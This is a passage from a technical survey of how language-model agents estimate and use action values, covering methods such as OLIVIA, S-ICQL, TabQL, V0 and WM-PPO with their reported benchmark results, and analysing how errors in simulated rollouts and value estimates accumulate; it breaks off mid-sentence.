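JitRL adds to the frozen model's logits, whereas *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them. Its agent chooses software tools one at a time. Just before the model would name a tool, the hidden state in its last layer is a vector $u$ that encodes the task and everything the agent has done so far. A language model normally scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector by a fixed set of weights. OLIVIA instead scores each tool $a$ with its own weights $\theta_a$, which it updates from feedback while the language model stays frozen.

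This makes the choice of tool a linear contextual bandit: a bandit in which each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. OLIVIA picks the tool with the highest value of

$$\theta_a^\top u + \alpha\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1} u}, \qquad \theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

The first term predicts the reward. The second is an exploration bonus like that of the upper confidence bound algorithm, except that it depends on the situation as well as the tool. After a choice with reward $r$, the program updates only the chosen tool:

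$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + u u^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r\,u$$

With a single feature fixed at $u = 1$, the prediction is an average that includes the starting guess. Suppose $A = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, so the tool starts with a predicted reward of 0.2. A success makes $A = 2$ and $b = 1.2$, which raises the prediction to 0.6. A failure then makes $A = 3$, which lowers the prediction to 0.4. Over the same two steps, the bonus shrinks from $\alpha$ to $0.58\alpha$.

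The prediction is a state-action value with a discount factor of 0, so it excludes any benefit a tool has from making later steps possible.

Yu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, on four sets of tool-use tasks. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of required tools that the agent chose. ReAct does not learn between tasks, and CLIN updates a written memory after each one. These are the results with Qwen3-4B:

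| Method | ToolBench | TaskBench | TaskBench-MM | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
| CLIN | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.307 |
| OLIVIA | 0.585 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.366 |

With Mistral-7B, OLIVIA came first on all four. A plain bandit did worse than ReAct in every case. The bandit's scores were identical under both language models, which suggests that it did not use their hidden states and that OLIVIA's advantage over it depends on them.

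The feedback in these tests was unusually good. After each choice, the program checked the tool against the task's reference list, which a deployed agent does not have, and gave a reward of 1 if the tool was on the list and still needed. On artificial data, Yu and colleagues compared this step-by-step reward with a single reward at the end of the episode. With only the final reward, F1 fell from 0.536 to 0.323, and the share of optimal choices fell from 98% to 36%.

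Replacing the scores can also make the agent's actions inconsistent with its reasoning. In a published example from early in a run, the model wrote that the user needed a short web address, but OLIVIA selected a tool for new arrivals on streaming services. All six of its choices were wrong. When the same task came up more than 900 episodes later, it found all three required tools, but only after three wrong choices. It selected one of the required tools just after the model had written that all tasks were complete.

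## Training a model to infer values from its context

OLIVIA needed its own weights for every tool because a language model's output layer scores tokens, not rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed reinforcement learning for language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that value-based methods are largely unexplored in this area, although they are well established elsewhere. Several recent systems train a network to estimate values from experience in its context. They differ in where the training signal comes from and in whether they still use the values after training.

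### Why token prediction does not yield values

A language model computes the probability $p(a)$ of each possible next token $a$ from its logits $z$:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training on tokens doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. In state 2 of the chain, logits of 0.64, 0.41 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 5.64, 5.41 and 5, but only the first set matches the values. The order of the logits can also differ from the order of the values, because it reflects how often each token came next in the training text. If most recorded agents tried the goal immediately, "try goal" would get the highest probability despite its value of 0.

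A value is also an average over many possible futures, while a trajectory shows only one of them. The usual solution is a value head, a small extra layer that turns the network's hidden state into a single number. Researchers train it to minimise the squared error against observed returns, which makes it predict their average. Another solution keeps the token output and uses a few tokens to represent ranges of return. Training fits the tokens' probabilities to the observed returns, and the program uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average of the ranges. Both solutions need returns as training targets, which ordinary text rarely contains.

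### Learning good values from poor play

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, replaced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's best-action labels with values that the network learns from recorded play of any quality. Their method, S-ICQL, uses a transformer with three heads, which output a policy $\pi(a \mid s; \beta)$, a state value $V(s; \beta)$ and a state-action value $Q(s, a; \beta)$, where $\beta$ is a prompt that describes the task.

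The prompt comes from a world model that is trained first. Its encoder compresses the last few steps into a vector, which its decoder uses to predict the next reward and state. Since the tasks differ in their rewards or dynamics, the decoder can predict well only if the vector identifies the task. The encoder is then frozen, and a short sequence of its vectors serves as the prompt. Raw transitions would mix information about the task with the behavior of the agent that collected them. For example, if an agent always moves right, its transitions will show moves to the right wherever the goal is.

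The Q head trains on a bootstrapped target, minimising

$$\big(r + \gamma V(s'; \beta) - Q(s, a; \beta)\big)^2$$

Taking the maximum over all actions, as Q-learning does, is risky with a fixed set of recordings, because some actions never occur in it and nothing corrects their estimates. S-ICQL instead fits $V$ to an upper expectile of the Q-values of recorded actions. An expectile is an average that weights errors unequally. Here the squared error gets weight $\omega$ when $Q$ is above $V$ and $1 - \omega$ when $Q$ is below $V$, with $\omega$ between 0.5 and 1.

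Suppose the data for state 2 contain each of the three actions equally often, with Q-values of 0.64, 0.41 and 0. With $\omega = 0.5$, the fitted state value is their average, 0.35. It rises to 0.56 with $\omega = 0.9$ and to 0.63 with $\omega = 0.99$, close to the best recorded action's value of 0.64.

The policy head learns by advantage-weighted regression. It imitates the recorded actions, but each one counts in proportion to

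$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s, a; \beta) - V(s; \beta)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ makes the weighting more selective. With $V = 0.56$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, moving right gets a weight of about 2.2, moving left 0.22 and trying the goal 0.004. The trained policy would then move right about 91% of the time, although only a third of the recorded actions did so. JitRL changes a frozen model's probabilities by the same kind of exponential factor at every decision, whereas S-ICQL builds the change into the weights. After training, only the policy head chooses actions.

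To test the method on poor data, Liu and colleagues trained it only on trajectories from medium-quality policies. In Reach, a robot arm must find a hidden target. In Cheetah-Vel, a simulated cheetah must run at an unknown speed and loses points for missing it, so scores closer to zero are better. In Ant-Dir, a four-legged robot must walk in an unknown direction. The table gives average returns on five new tasks of each kind. IC-IQL, the strongest competitor, also adds a Q-learning objective to Algorithm Distillation but uses it to train only the output heads.

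| Method | Reach | Cheetah-Vel | Ant-Dir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 715 | −162 | 174 |
| Algorithm Distillation | 626 | −77 | 184 |
| IC-IQL | 727 | −75 | 500 |
| S-ICQL | 744 | −58 | 600 |

The lead over IC-IQL on Reach is smaller than its standard error, but the other two leads are clear. Poor data also hurt S-ICQL less than they hurt imitation. On Ant-Dir, replacing a mixture of good and bad play with medium-quality play lowered the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's return by 71%, from 591 to 174, and S-ICQL's by 26%, from 813 to 600.

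The value heads account for only part of the improvement. With the mixed data on Ant-Dir, the return was 591 with neither the world-model prompt nor Q-learning, 694 with Q-learning alone, 784 with the prompt alone, and 813 with both. On Reach and Cheetah-Vel, Q-learning alone helped more than the prompt alone.

Liu and colleagues better isolated the effect of the values in a separate experiment, where they trained on suboptimal trajectories and tested on the same tasks. S-ICQL earned more reward than the best trajectory in its data, while the version without Q-learning never did. The values must have let it combine good parts of different trajectories, as Q-learning can on the chain. Because these were training tasks, the result shows that the network learned good values from suboptimal data, but not that it could infer values for a new task from its context.

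### Putting values into the context

A network can also receive value estimates as input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a value head to Algorithm Distillation. After every step, the program writes the head's latest prediction into the context, beside the state, action and reward. They define the context value as the expected return given both the current state and the context:

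$$V(s, C) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\; C_t = C]$$

In state 2 of the chain, this value should be low while the agent is still searching and close to 0.64 once the context contains a success in state 4.

The training target is cruder than the definition. The program saves the source algorithm's policy at intervals, measures each saved policy's average return, and uses that average as the target for every step the policy took. A skilled policy on the chain would get the same target in state 4, where the true value is 1, as in state 7, where it is 0.51. The prediction therefore measures how well the agent currently plays and can't be used to rank the actions in a state.

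This weakens the theoretical argument for the method. Zhang and colleagues prove that a one-step target, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}, C_{t+1})$, varies less than a full return, but the proof assumes true context values. They also trained the head on state-by-state values from PPO's critic, the network that estimates these values during training. Those targets raised returns on two of six kinds of task and lowered them on the other four, so finer values did not consistently help.

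The six kinds of task came from Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with walls, keys, doors and lava. On 20 unseen layouts of each kind, the method had a higher average return than Algorithm Distillation on all six. The gains were small, from 0.003 to 0.044, and both methods usually scored above 0.9. The agent also became more consistent on five of the six. In Unlock, where it must fetch a key and open a door, the share of episodes that scored at least 5% below the previous one fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. In one of the lava tasks, that share rose from 3.7% to 5.2%.

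The policy uses the predicted values in its context. Returns were lower when Zhang and colleagues trained the value head but left its predictions out of the context, and when they replaced the predictions with a number that depended only on the time step. Setting the predicted value to zero or freezing it while the policy was running also lowered returns on both kinds of task they tried.

*TabQL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts state-action values into the context of a frozen tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. Given rows with known labels, the model predicts the label of a new row. In TabQL, a row holds a state and an action, and the label is a Q-value. A row from the chain might read "state 3, right, 0.8".

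The labels come from an ordinary deep Q-network, which uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table:

1. During a warm-up, the Q-network chooses the actions and trains on the results. The program stores each step with the network's estimate of its value.
2. After a preset number of steps, the tabular model takes over the choice of action. It receives the most recent rows, predicts a value for each available action, and the program usually takes the highest.
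3. The Q-network labels each new step and continues to train.

The program prompts the tabular model and trains the Q-network. It stores rewards and next states, but the tabular model's input contains only states, actions and labels. All learning from reward therefore happens in the Q-network, by gradient descent. The tabular model only smooths the Q-network's estimates and extends them to new rows.

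That smoothing still seems to help. In tests on small standard environments, returns rose from the Q-network's level to near-optimal soon after the switch, while deep Q-learning baselines needed about ten times as many steps. A filter that removes rows with poor labels may explain some of the increase.

The result depends on the length of the warm-up. In the Taxi game, a warm-up of 3,000 steps led to a poor policy that never recovered, while 5,000 steps or more worked reliably. Liu and colleagues explain the threshold with a theory that treats the labels' error as fixed once the warm-up ends, although in their algorithm the Q-network keeps learning. They found no reliable signal for when to end the warm-up, so the user has to tune its length for each environment. They also expect the method to need a more expressive model for images or large continuous spaces.

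### Values for written answers

The same definitions apply to text. Yang and colleagues define the state as the question plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token, with a reward that usually comes only at the end. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no discounting, the state value is the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer.

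A critic given only an unfinished answer must infer both the correct answer and how the policy tends to continue. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave the critic evidence of both. They generated 32 answers to each mathematics question with Qwen3-1.7B and marked each as right or wrong. To estimate the value of a position in one answer, the critic reads the other answers and their marks. The critic is also a Qwen3-1.7B model, fine-tuned to output the probability of success through existing token logits instead of an added value head.

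The context must not contain the answer being evaluated or its mark. Otherwise, the critic could copy the mark, and the advantage (the reward minus the predicted value) would be zero at every token. To test this, Manvi and colleagues trained a critic that could copy the mark. Its training loss fell to zero, and its predictions had no correlation with those of the critic that could not.

To measure accuracy, they took 16 answers and chose nine evenly spaced positions in each. From every position, they had the policy write eight new continuations and used the share of correct ones as the reference value. The table gives the average squared error.

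| Position in the answer | No other answers | Other answers in context |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The context cut the error by more than half throughout. The critic without context was very poor, since always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The critic with context was still imprecise in the middle of an answer, where its squared error of 0.12 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.35. Noise in the reference values explains little of this, because estimating them from eight continuations adds at most 0.03 to the squared error.

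On two sets of competition problems, the prediction loss fell in proportion to $k^{-0.16}$, where $k$ is the number of answers in the context. Doubling the number of answers therefore reduces the loss by about 10%, and going from 1 answer to 32 reduces it by about 43%. Some of this gain doesn't depend on understanding the answers, because their average mark already estimates the chance of success before the first token. Testing a critic that receives only this average would show how much of the gain comes from comparing the texts.

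The effect on training suggests that the critic learned to predict more than the average. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much it relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, PPO credits each token only with the change in predicted value, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, so a critic that gave every position the same value would give the policy no training signal. The next table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after PPO training on 1,024 answers. Before this training, the policy scored 9.5%.

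| Critic | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Without other answers | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| With other answers | 16.6% | 29.3% |

GRPO, which needs no critic, scored 19.0%. The count of 1,024 excludes the additional answers in the critic's context, so the best result used more information about each question than the count includes. But fine-tuning the policy on the correct answers in the whole dataset reached only 13.0%, so more data alone would not have been enough. All these experiments used one small model and questions whose answers are either right or wrong.

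*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the policy's chance of success before the policy writes anything. The value model's context is a record of 256 earlier questions, each marked with whether the policy solved it. When the policy changes during training, *V0* updates this record instead of retraining the value model.

Language models often estimate numbers imprecisely, so the last step uses TabPFN, as TabQL does. A frozen text model turns each question into a vector, and a trained adapter converts the vector into table columns. TabPFN, also frozen, then predicts the result for the new question. During training, V0 could learn to rate every question by the policy's overall success rate. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues add a ranking loss that compares solved and failed questions under the same record. The overall success rate is the same for both, so it can't help to rank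 them.

They saved three policies at many points in training and estimated each saved version's true success rate from ten answers per question. The next table covers questions that V0 had not seen in training. The within-version score (AUC) is the chance that the value model rates a question the policy solves above one it fails, where guessing scores 0.5. The between-version score is how often the value model correctly predicts which of two versions does better on the same question. The ordinary value model has the same architecture as the policy and is continually fine-tuned alongside it.

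| Policy | Within versions, ordinary | Within versions, V0 | Between versions, ordinary | Between versions, V0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.71 | 47% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.69 | 30% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.69 | 51% | 84% |

The between-version score gives the clearest evidence that the record affects V0's predictions. It compares versions on the same question, so V0 can distinguish them only by their records, though it could do so largely from their overall success rates. The within-version score measures how well V0 predicts which questions a policy will solve, and V0 does only moderately well. Signs of difficulty in a question's wording could also raise this score, so it does not show how much the record contributes.

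V0's probabilities were also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.27 to 0.58 for the ordinary model. The within-version scores were much higher, about 0.9, when the test allowed questions that had appeared earlier in training, so those scores partly reflect memory.

Zhang and colleagues use V0 to choose an action, although it does not value individual tokens. Given several language models and a record for each, a program sends each question to the model with the highest predicted score. The score can also take cost into account. This is greedy action selection on state-action values in a one-step task where each model is an action.

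### Predicting the next state and then valuing it

In-Context Policy Iteration simulates whole episodes, whereas *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts only one step and uses a trained critic to estimate the return from there. It therefore uses bootstrapping instead of Monte Carlo estimation. Its tasks give a reward of 1 for success at the end and nothing before, without discounting, so the value of an action is the expected value of the state it leads to.

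The WM-PPO method uses three separately trained versions of Qwen3-4B. A policy proposes four actions, a world model predicts the text the environment would return after each one, and a critic estimates the probability of success from each predicted state.

Gao and colleagues first tested these values with a fixed policy on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agent sampled four actions at each step and chose among them in different ways.

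| How the agent chose | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| First action sampled | 54.4% |
| Most common of the four | 56.9% |
| Critic, with next states predicted by the untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with next states predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the real next states | 70.4% |

The third row is closest to value prompting because a model without extra training does the simulation, as in In-Context Policy Iteration. Its lead over the most common action is about 13 of 274 games, so the difference is only suggestive. The trained world model provided most of the benefit of real next states, even though it rarely predicted hidden objects. It exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, and 26% of those that revealed something new.

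For most choices, the critic was poor at identifying the better action. Gao and colleagues compared 195 pairs of actions whose success rates differed over three real continuations, and the critic ordered only 57% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy rose to 71% in the quarter of pairs where the critic's two estimates differed most. The critic was most reliable where the choice mattered most, ordering 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one action always succeeded and the other always failed.

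WM-PPO uses this pattern during training. The agent always executes the first of its four sampled actions, and the program compares the predicted values of all four. If the four actions differ, the preferred one gets an extra advantage of 3/4 and each of the others gets −1/4. The program multiplies these advantages by a weight that depends on the size of the gap in predicted values. To set the weights, it returns to random points in earlier episodes, tries a different action and plays on to the end. Preferences with a given gap size get zero weight if they have not led to better real outcomes. The average of the four predicted values is also an extra target for the critic.

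The next table shows the success of the trained policy acting alone on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld's simulated school experiments. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a similar number of real steps | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| Same replayed branches, no comparison of candidates | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Candidates compared by a directly learned Q-value | 84.4% | 46.1% |
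| Candidates compared by predicted next states | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Full WM-PPO, with the extra target for the critic | 87.5% | 52.9% |

Comparing candidates clearly helped, since the fourth row beats the second by 10 points on ALFWorld and 6 on ScienceWorld. The evidence for predicting the next state first is weaker. The third and fourth rows differ only in how the program values the candidates, and the differences in their scores, 4.0 and 1.1 points, are small compared with the variation between runs. Predicted states did give better comparisons when the gap between two actions was large. Among ScienceWorld training pairs with such a gap and different outcomes, using predicted states ranked the successful action higher in 85% of cases, compared with 76% for the directly learned Q-values.

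In one ScienceWorld task, a large gap between the values of two actions matched a large difference in outcomes. The agent must focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on the air is allowed, but air can't go into a box. Critics from three runs valued focusing on the air at 0.03 to 0.34 and walking to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. In real continuations, the agent succeeded in 0 of 24 attempts after focusing on the air and 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

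Training WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar number of real steps. WM-PPO runs simulations only during training, and its finished policy chooses actions without the world model or the critic, whereas In-Context Policy Iteration runs simulations at every decision.

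## How accurate the value estimates are

How accurate the value estimates must be depends on how the program uses them. Greedy action selection only requires the best action to have the highest estimate. Bootstrapping also requires the estimates to have the right magnitude, because each one is used to compute the estimate for an earlier state. The estimates must also be for a policy close to the one the agent will follow.

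### Order, size and policy

An error in the value estimates can leave the agent's choice unchanged in one state but cause a wrong choice in the state before it. In state 3 of the eight-state chain, the best values are 0.80 for moving right, 0.51 for moving left and 0 for trying the goal. If all three estimates are 0.4 too low, they become 0.40, 0.11 and −0.40, and a greedy agent still moves right. But the bootstrapped target for moving right in state 2 becomes 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. If the estimate for moving left in state 2 is the correct 0.41, the agent moves left, away from the goal.

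Conversely, estimates can be close to the true values but useless for choosing between actions. Suppose two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.8 in one state, and 0.2 and 0.1 in another. An estimator that gives 0.85 to both actions in the first state and 0.15 to both in the second is off by only 0.05 each time, but its estimates don't show which action is better. *Digi-Q* (2025), which trains value functions for agents that operate devices, describes this failure in one variant, whose Q-values hardly changed with the action. Trained critics for written answers can fail in a similar way. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a PPO critic's estimates were almost the same as the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. The critic's average error on new data was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the plain average.

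An estimate can also be exact for the wrong policy. Suppose one action earns 0.5 for certain, while another leads to a state with ten moves, one of which earns 1 and the others nothing. The second action is worth 0.1 to an agent that moves at random but 1 to an agent that knows the right move. *ProAct* (2026) runs this risk because its language model needs three to six seconds for each step. To save time, it estimates values from rollouts of a random policy instead. These estimates are quick and vary little. They would still rank the moves correctly on the chain, but not in the ten-move example.

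Exploration creates a smaller mismatch of the same kind. SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning and described in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), builds its target from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. If the agent moves right from state 2 and then tries the goal in state 3, the SARSA target for the first move is 0 while the Q-learning target stays at 0.64, and each target is correct for its own policy.

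### How errors add up in a simulation

A rollout in In-Context Policy Iteration can last eight steps on the chain, with four predictions per step, or 32 in all. If each prediction is independently right 99% of the time, all 32 are right about 72% of the time ($0.99^{32}$). At 95% accuracy per prediction, this falls to about 19%.

How often this changes the agent's action depends on how the errors affect the return. As a harsh case, suppose that any wrong prediction reduces the return to 0 and that the rollout policy otherwise plays perfectly. From state 2, the rollout for moving right takes three steps (12 predictions), and the rollout for moving left takes five steps (20 predictions).

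| Accuracy of each prediction | Rollout for right is correct | Rollout for left is correct | Agent moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 82% | 89% |
| 95% | 54% | 36% | 64% |

The agent moves right whenever that rollout is correct. If both rollouts fail, all three actions tie at 0, and the agent moves right one time in three.

Averaging many rollouts per action would lead to the correct choice of action, but the value estimates would still be much too low. At 95% accuracy, the averages would approach 0.35 for right and 0.15 for left, while the true values are 0.64 and 0.41. The errors act like a second discount factor of $0.95^4 = 0.81$ per step, which could still make an agent wrongly prefer a small nearby reward to a larger, more distant one.

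Real errors, however, are correlated. A model that misreads a rule will probably misread it in every rollout, and averaging can't remove an error that every rollout shares. Other errors are harmless. In the Distractor Chain, for example, the second number is random, but guessing it wrong doesn't affect the reward.

The 99% and 95% figures are only illustrations. Brooks and colleagues report that Codex's accuracy limited which tasks they could use, but they give no error rate.

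### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose three actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages about 0.585, which is 0.085 too high, because it is usually one with positive noise. With ten equal actions, the highest estimate averages about 0.654.

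This overestimate doesn't lead to a worse choice when the actions are equally good. When their values differ, the noise matters only if it reverses their order. In state 2, where moving right is worth 0.64 and moving left is worth 0.41, the same noise would make the estimate for left higher than the estimate for right about 5% of the time.

Comparisons between states are more vulnerable to noise in the estimates. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single option, worth a known 0.5, and another leads to a state with ten options, each worth 0.4 but estimated with noise of 0.1. The highest of those ten estimates averages 0.55. An agent that bootstraps from the maximum will usually choose the worse state, because that state has more options whose values can be overestimated.

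Bootstrapping can also pass the excess back from state to state. If every state adds 0.085 and the discount factor is 0.8, the total approaches 0.085 / (1 − 0.8), or about 0.42. A region with no rewards could then look as good as moving left from state 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total would approach 8.5. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it.

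In-Context Policy Iteration avoids this build-up because it takes a maximum only when choosing the real action, while the rollout policy picks the simulated actions. REMEMBERER's experiments also avoid it, because their targets are whole observed returns.

Taking the maximum over several rollouts inflates values in a different way. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes a common practice in training models that score an agent's steps, which is to label an action 1 if any of several rollouts succeeds and 0 otherwise. The average label is then the chance of at least one success, rather than the expected return of a single rollout. With eight rollouts, an action that leads to success 20% of the time gets a 1 in 83% of cases, and an action that succeeds half the time gets a 1 in more than 99%. The better action still scores higher on average, but the gap between the two shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.16.

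### Predicting the motion of simulated robots

Simulation errors are easier to measure when states are numbers. Benechehab, Attia El Hili and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Large Language Models*, tested whether frozen Llama 3 models could continue the recorded movements of simulated robots. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their method, Disentangled In-Context Learning (DICL), has four steps:

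1. A robot moves under a fixed policy, and a program records each variable, such as a joint angle or a speed, as a series of numbers.
2. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, converts the variables into combinations that are not linearly correlated. This matters because the language model forecasts each series separately.
3. The program rescales each series and writes it as whole numbers of up to three digits. Llama 3 has one token for every number from 0 to 999, so its token probabilities give a full distribution over the next value.
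4. The program converts the forecasts back into the original variables.

Benechehab and colleagues compared three versions of the method against a small neural network trained on the same context. One version forecasts only the states, another forecasts the actions as well, and a plain version skips the conversion in step 2. The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven tasks.

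| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 3.80 | 0.53 |
| DICL, states only | 3.72 | 0.50 |
| DICL, states and actions | 4.12 | 0.45 |
| Small trained network | 4.06 | 0.55 |

The differences in error were small compared with the confidence intervals, which ranged from about ±0.3 to ±0.6. Larger models did not clearly help either. With states only, the error was 3.89 for the 1-billion-weight model and 3.59 for the 70-billion-weight model, and their intervals overlapped.

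#### Calibration

A forecaster of this kind is calibrated if the true value falls below its stated 10% point 10% of the time, below its 90% point 90% of the time, and so on. Benechehab and colleagues conclude that the language models are well calibrated, and show a close match for one variable, the angle of a simulated cheetah's back foot. The averages in the table suggest a weaker match. They are Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, which normally measure the largest gap between the stated and observed percentages on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, so 0.45 is a large gap.

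The best-calibrated version also had the largest error, which can happen because a forecaster can be calibrated by giving wide ranges and still miss by a lot. The calibration here is for the probabilities of the next state, so even perfect calibration would not show that a value calculated from a long simulation is right.

#### Estimating the value of a policy

To test the value estimates, Benechehab and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the first 500 steps of an episode and had it predict the rewards for up to 500 more. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both DICL versions matched a network trained on steps from the same policy, while the plain version had trouble forecasting the rewards on their own. On HalfCheetah, the plain version did much better than DICL and the network, so someone with a new robot would not know in advance which version to trust. The researchers suspect that HalfCheetah's reward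 depends strongly on a variable that DICL predicted badly.

For horizons shorter than 500 steps, Benechehab and colleagues filled in the rest of the episode with the actual rewards, which makes the error in the total look smaller. The test also evaluates only predictions of how much a fixed policy will earn, not of which action is better. Comparing actions would require running the model one step at a time, with a separate call for every variable, which they consider too much computation for many applications.

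They also proved a limit on how far simulated steps can distort a return. Suppose the agent mostly acts in the real environment, but at each step there is a probability $p$ that the program starts a simulated branch of $k$ steps. Then

$$|\eta - \hat\eta| \le \frac{2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\; r_{\max}\; k^2\, p\,\varepsilon(T)$$

where $\eta$ is the true expected return, $\hat\eta$ is the return with the simulated branches, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $T$ is the minimum length of the context. The last term, $\varepsilon(T)$, limits the model's error in a single step. It is a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

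Because of the $k^2$ factor, the error bound grows quickly as simulations get longer. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards are between 0 and 1, $T = 1$, $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then with one simulated step per branch the return can be off by at most about 2, out of a possible 100. With ten steps the limit is 198, which is more than the whole range of returns and so guarantees nothing. Benechehab and colleagues used single simulated steps in their training experiments. These sped up early learning on two of three robots, but performance fell as the share of simulated data grew.

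### Simulating text environments

For text, early tests gave poor results. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on predicting how actions change the state of text games, and called it "still an unreliable world simulator". Later work has mostly trained the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reviews findings that fine-tuning makes simulations substantially more faithful and that reinforcement learning improves them further, though the gain from fine-tuning depends on the environment's complexity and how much behaviour the training data covers. We can infer little from these results about frozen models that get their examples from the prompt.

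The usual scores for text simulators also measure the wrong thing for value estimation. They measure how closely the predicted text matches the real text, but *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a close match does not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision after reading the prediction. "The chest is locked" and "The chest is unlocked" differ by two letters, but the agent needs a key only if the chest is locked. A loose paraphrase of the real text could score much worse without changing any of the values.

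### Asking a model for a value and checking the answer

The most direct measurement of prompted values uses math problems. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B-Base start solving problems and cut its solutions off partway. They had the same model continue each unfinished solution several times and took the share of correct answers as its true value. They then showed the unfinished solutions to other models and asked them to rate the chance of success from 0 to 10, in whole numbers. One version of the prompt also said that the solver had 8 billion weights and gave its average success rate.

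| Model that estimates the value | Squared error, solver described | Squared error, solver not described |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained as a critic | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The prompted Qwen model estimated the size of the values less accurately than a constant answer of 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25. GPT-5's squared error of 0.129 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.36, and these figures alone don't establish that it beat a constant answer. The success rate in the example prompt is 0.29. If the test solutions had the same average, answering 0.29 every time would give an error of at most 0.21, and less if many of the true values lay strictly between 0 and 1.

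Shan and colleagues attribute the error to GPT-5's unfamiliarity with the policy. They argue that it can follow the mathematics but doesn't know how often this particular solver will succeed. Giving GPT-5 a description of the solver cut its error by about a fifth, which supports their explanation, though most of the error remained. A sharper test would have GPT-5 start the solutions itself and estimate its own chances of completing them correctly. If the error stayed high, ignorance of the solver could not be the main cause. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model, and the experiment doesn't show how well its successors would do.

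These figures measure the size of the values rather than their order. Shan and colleagues tested ranking only with trained critics, asking each to pick the best of several possible next passages. Their best critic picked the better of two in 71% of cases and the best of eight in 33%, where guessing would give 50% and 12.5%. Choosing among continuations of one solution is hard because they share the same problem and beginning, so their values are often close. A wrong pick may therefore lose little value, but the results show only how often the critic was right.

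In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), a frozen model sees the frames of a robot video in shuffled order and rates how far the task has progressed in each, from 0 to 100. Shuffling stops it from simply giving higher numbers to later frames. Examples in the prompt improved the ratings, even when they came from other tasks or showed people instead of robots. Progress is not the same as expected return, though, because a robot that has folded most of a shirt may be about to drop it and receive no reward.

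### What the value-prompting papers measured

Most papers that choose actions by value report how well the agent did and not how accurate the values were.

| System | Main result | Error in the values |
|---|---|---|
| In-Context Policy Iteration | Regret on six tasks | Not reported |
| REMEMBERER | Success on WebShop and WikiHow | Reported for stored and stated values |
| Feng and colleagues' frozen maze agent | Average reward | Not reported |
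| JitRL | Success on websites, scores in games | Not reported |

REMEMBERER's stored values closely match the rewards the agent earned, but only on average, so large errors in individual rows could cancel out. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the error in the values that the model itself generated, but not whether those values were in the right order.

For JitRL, the convergence proof at least shows where errors would come from. Let $\pi$ be the current policy. The program averages $n_a$ stored returns, where return $i$ came from state $s_i$ under an older policy $\pi_i$. The error of the average is

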